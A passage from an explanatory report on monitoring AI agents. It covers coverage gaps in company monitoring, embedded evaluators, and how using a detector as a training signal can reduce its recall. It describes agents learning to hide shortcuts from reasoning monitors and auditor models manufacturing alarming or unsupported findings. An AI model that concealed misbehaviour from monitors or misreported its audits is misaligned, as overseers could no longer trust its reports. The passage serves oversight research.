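The first row deserves particular attention. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) says OpenAI reported that monitoring missed less than 0.1% of its traffic. But OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors did not run on the cybersecurity evaluations that led to the Hugging Face incident, so they did not detect it. In the running example, 0.1% of the traffic is 100 sessions, which could include every bad one. The paper also reports that a METR pilot assessment found that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed calls to subagents, which are agents that another agent starts.

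monika_j and Hobbhahn list six claims for an assessor to test inside a company. They put coverage of all internal deployments first, ahead of the claims about detection and trust. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify each claim a developer makes. This is more demanding than reviewing the developer's report, because the evaluators can run their own attacks and look for unmonitored agents.

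In November 2026, Apollo announced one of the first trials, a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators will work inside the company for four months. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers can tell whether the evaluators found no problem or were unable to look. GovAI recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. That is a sensible minimum because companies change their models so often.

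### When a detector becomes a training signal

A company that finds misbehaviour will want to train it away, and the detector's score is a convenient reward or penalty. But this training removes the misbehaviour the detector catches and may leave the rest.

Suppose the billing company penalises its agent whenever the probe flags a bad session. The probe used to catch 90 of every 100 bad sessions. If training eliminates 80 of those 90 and none of the 10 that the probe missed, 20 bad sessions remain. The agent behaves much better, but the probe's recall has fallen from 90% to 50%, even though the agent has not learned to hide. If the company still assumes a recall of 90%, it will estimate from the probe's 10 correct flags that only about 11 bad sessions remain.

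An agent may also learn to hide what it does. In Gans and Holden's model, stronger auditing deters some violations, but those that remain are better hidden. Penalizing the agent's written reasoning could have a similar effect. Suppose the agent takes 100 shortcuts before the penalty and mentions 90 of them in its reasoning. Afterwards it takes 50 and mentions 30. Mentioned shortcuts have fallen by two-thirds, but unmentioned ones have doubled from 10 to 20. A monitor that looks only for admissions in the reasoning can then catch at most 60% of the shortcuts, down from 90%.

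Training an auditor on another model's scores can cause the opposite error. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models. When the reward depended on how concerning its findings looked, or on whether it identified a planted behaviour, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

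A judge that compared two investigations of the same model gave a more reliable reward. Half of the best version's training used models without a planted behaviour, which the team found necessary to keep false positives low. That version scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the larger Opus 4.6. These scores come from the team's own evaluations, so a builder would still need to test such an auditor on ordinary sessions.

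A milder form of the same problem can occur even when the detector isn't used as a reward. A company that trains several versions of an agent and keeps the one with the fewest flags may choose the version whose misbehaviour the detector is worst at finding. To measure this, the company needs at least one check that plays no part in training or in choosing between versions, such as human review of a random sample. If flags fall sharply while reviewers find as many problems as before, the detector's recall has fallen and the agent has not improved.
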